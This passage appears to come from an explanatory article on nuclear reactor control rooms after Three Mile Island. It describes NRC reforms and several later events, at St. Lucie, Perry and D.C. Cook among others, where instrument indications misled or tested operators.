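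After the accident, the NRC required control rooms to show the actual position of relief valves. It also required plants to review their control rooms for human-factors problems and to add a display of the most important safety readings and an instrument showing how close the cooling water was to boiling. New emergency procedures let operators respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, before they had identified the cause. In 1980, the NRC raised the examination's pass mark to 80% and set a minimum of 70% for each part. It later required simulators that matched the operators' own plant.

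These changes addressed the causes that investigators had identified, but it is harder to say how much each one would have helped. Even with the same training, the crew might have ended the accident within minutes if the valve indication had been correct. Better training might also have led them to doubt the light. Plants made many of the changes at around the same time, so researchers cannot use the plants' later safety record to separate the effects.

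### Misleading indications since Three Mile Island

An instrument that measures a valve's position can fail. NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025) describes a later event at Dresden Unit 2 in Illinois in which a relief valve stuck open but its failed position sensor showed it as closed. The operators were surprised when the temperature rose in the pool that receives the valve's steam. At Fort Calhoun in Nebraska, a faulty position indication coincided with a power failure that degraded the computer displays the crew would normally have used to check it.

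The NRC published its review in December 2025 but first drafted it in 2010, and the most recent events it describes are from 2007. Two of the events in the review show how operators can read a display correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

On 29 June 2006, faulty software at St. Lucie Unit 2 in Florida calculated a slightly low value for the flow of water to the steam generators. The plant used this value to calculate the reactor's power, which is roughly the flow multiplied by the heat each kilogram of water gains. If the calculated flow were 1% too low, for example, a reactor running at 101% would appear to be at 100%. The control room showed less power than the reactor was producing, and the operator raised the power above the licensed limit.

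Checking a second instrument might not have helped. Plants regularly adjust their neutron detectors, which also measure power, to agree with the calculation based on water flow. An error in the calculation can therefore spread to the detectors that operators would use to check it. To catch the error, an operator would need to know which readings were independent of the calculation.

The second event, at the Perry plant in Ohio in November 2007, involved two status lights. One showed that a power supply for the digital feedwater controls was working normally, but the supply had deteriorated and could not carry the full load when another failed. The main feedwater pumps stopped and the reactor shut down. The second light showed that a backup cooling system was ready, but the system started and then stopped because maintenance staff had left it set up incorrectly. That left one high-pressure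 system to supply the reactor with water.

Neither light measured what the operators needed to know. The first could not show how the power supply would perform under a heavier load, and the second could not show whether the backup system would keep running once it started. A written question such as "What does this light measure?" could reveal this misunderstanding, if whoever wrote it knew the answer. The NRC suggests that better indications would have prevented or reduced the operators' difficulties, and recommends training on how instruments and controls can degrade.

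Operators handled a more recent fault well. According to an event report to the NRC, a manufacturer's design error caused two position signals for a steam valve at the D.C. Cook plant in Michigan to disagree in November 2024. The control system opened the valve to 97%. The extra steam flow drew more heat from the reactor, and its power rose to 102.8%. In less than two minutes, operators noticed the control rods withdrawing, switched them to manual control and reduced the load on the turbine.

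The crew at Cook had an advantage over the one at St. Lucie because the control rods visibly moved and the steam flow increased. At St. Lucie, the faulty figure made an excessive power level look normal. The contrast therefore reflects how noticeable the faults were more than how skilled the crews were.

Event reports also give a selective picture of how operators handle bad indications. Plants must report events that meet certain criteria, such as exceeding a limit in their licence, but an operator who doubts a reading and checks it before anything happens may leave no public record. The NRC then screens the reports for the most serious risks. Its analysts screened out 141 of the 165 event reports from 2024 at the first stage and examined the other 24 further (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). This is a sensible way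 to find threats to the reactor, but a misunderstanding that did no harm could easily be among the 141. Plants could recover some of these cases by asking crews at the end of a shift whether any indication had misled them or nearly done so.
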